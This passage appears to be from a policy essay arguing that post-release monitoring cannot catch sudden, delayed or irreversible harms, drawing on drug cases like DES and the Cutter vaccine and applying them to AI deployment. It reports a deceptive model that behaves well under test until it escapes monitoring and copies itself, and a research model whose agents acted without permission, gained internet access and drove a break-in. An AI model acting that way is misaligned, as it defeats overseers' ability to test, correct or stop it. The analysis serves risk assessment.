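Monitoring can still work because deaths from a drug usually come one at a time. Suppose ten million people take a drug that would kill 1 in 100,000 of them, or about 100 people. If regulators recognise the danger and the company withdraws the drug after the tenth death, the other 90 or so survive.

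Another product might have a 1% chance of causing a single disaster that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is also 100, but monitoring may save nobody. Monitors have a 99% chance of finding nothing because no disaster happens. If one does happen, all 10,000 people die before the monitors can respond. Multiplying users by risk and time, as for the delay over Vioxx, does not help here because there may be no early deaths to learn from.

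A drug can also harm only a limited number of people, usually those who take it, and they are generally the people it is meant to help. Regulators are stricter about mistakes that could harm many people at once. In April 1955, days after the United States licensed the first polio vaccine, batches from Cutter Laboratories turned out to contain live virus. The vaccine caused about 40,000 mostly mild cases of polio, paralysed about 200 people and killed 10. Some of the victims were unvaccinated and had caught the virus from others. Cutter recalled its vaccine within about two weeks. To prevent another such accident, the government tightened the tests that batches had to pass before anyone received them, rather than relying on faster recalls.

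Software can also fail everywhere at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Copies of an AI model likewise share their faults. If thousands of companies used one model to manage their computers, a malicious instruction that worked on one copy might work on all of them within hours. A developer can reduce this danger by releasing each update to a few customers first, provided the fault appears before everyone else has the new version.

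### DES and harm to the next generation

Monitoring also fails if harm takes too long to appear. Doctors gave diethylstilbestrol (DES) to pregnant women for about three decades. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and his colleagues in Boston reported on eight young women with a vaginal cancer that was extremely rare at their age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, but none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had.

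Eight patients were enough to link the disease to the drug because the disease was otherwise extremely rare. If it had been common, doctors might never have traced it to a drug that the patients' mothers had taken 20 years earlier.

The FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy later that year. By then, an estimated 5 to 10 million Americans had been exposed to it, either as pregnant women or before birth. About 1 in 1,000 of the daughters exposed before birth developed the cancer, and new cases continued to appear long after doctors stopped prescribing the drug to pregnant women. When harm takes this long to appear, even perfect monitoring is inadequate. If 100,000 women a year take a drug that causes harm after 20 years, about two million will have taken it before the first case appears.

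No safety trial before release would have run for 20 years either. But a trial of about 1,600 pregnant women in Chicago had found in 1953 that DES did not prevent miscarriage. US law did not yet require evidence that a drug worked, and doctors kept prescribing DES. A requirement to show benefit could have prevented much of the harm before anyone knew about the cancer. The same reasoning may apply to AI products whose effects will take years to appear, such as chatbots for small children. Before millions of children use a chatbot, the company may be unable to show that it does no harm over a childhood, but could show that it benefits them.

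### When the first case may be too late

A biological attack would harm people who had never used the AI model that helped the attacker, and the harm would continue to spread after the developer had switched the model off. If an outbreak began with ten cases and doubled every five days, there would be about ten million cases after 100 days. A quick rollback, the main advantage a hosted model has over a drug, might prevent another attack but would not stop this outbreak.

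The likelihood of such an attack is very uncertain. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss mostly measured biological knowledge and the ability to solve laboratory problems, and answering questions correctly is much easier than growing and releasing a pathogen. But OpenAI had already begun treating a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. Developers can't wait for a reliable count of attacks before deciding how to release a model, so they have to rely on imperfect tests. In Gans's model, reversibility adds little to the case for release when the possible damage is this large.

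Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, could also leave them with no way to correct the problem. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it could escape monitoring. If it copied itself to computers elsewhere, switching off the original would not stop the copies, and the developer of a hosted model would be as unable to withdraw it as one that had published the weights.

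### Whether smaller incidents would come first

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that disasters rarely come without warning. An AI system good enough to help with a successful attack would probably have helped with several failed ones, and a system that escaped permanently would probably have escaped briefly before. The Hugging Face break-in supports this view. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation found that an internal research model running with reduced safeguards was the main driver of the attack. The model's agents had worked together without permission and gained access to the internet. The incident did real damage, but far less than a permanent loss of control would, and OpenAI paused some training and changed its safeguards.

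A calculation shows how much protection such warnings might give. Suppose small incidents are ten times as common as disasters with the same cause, and that they happen in random order. The chance that at least one small incident comes before the first disaster is 10/11, or 91%. But if monitors notice only half of the incidents, and the developer fixes the cause of only half of those, one incident in four leads to a correction. The chance of a correction before the first disaster then falls to 2.5/3.5, or about 71%. That would be a valuable safeguard for most products, but the remaining 29% chance that the disaster comes first is far too high if it could kill millions.

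The calculation also assumes that small incidents stay ten times as common as disasters. With a more capable model, attempts that used to fail could succeed, so developers might see fewer warnings before a disaster just as the danger increased.

People may also miss a warning. In 1993 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of their building in Tokyo. They had used a harmless vaccine strain, so nobody fell ill. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the authorities learned of the attempted attack only after the cult released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people.

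The developer of a hosted model might be more likely than the Tokyo police to notice a failed attempt, because the attackers' questions would be in its logs. If attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would see their questions. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore loses a source of warnings and can't respond to a warning by changing the model the attackers are using. Governments would have to rely on other defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and preparing to make vaccines quickly. Wallace and colleagues also call for investment in such defences, because they think even small open-weight models may eventually reach the High level.
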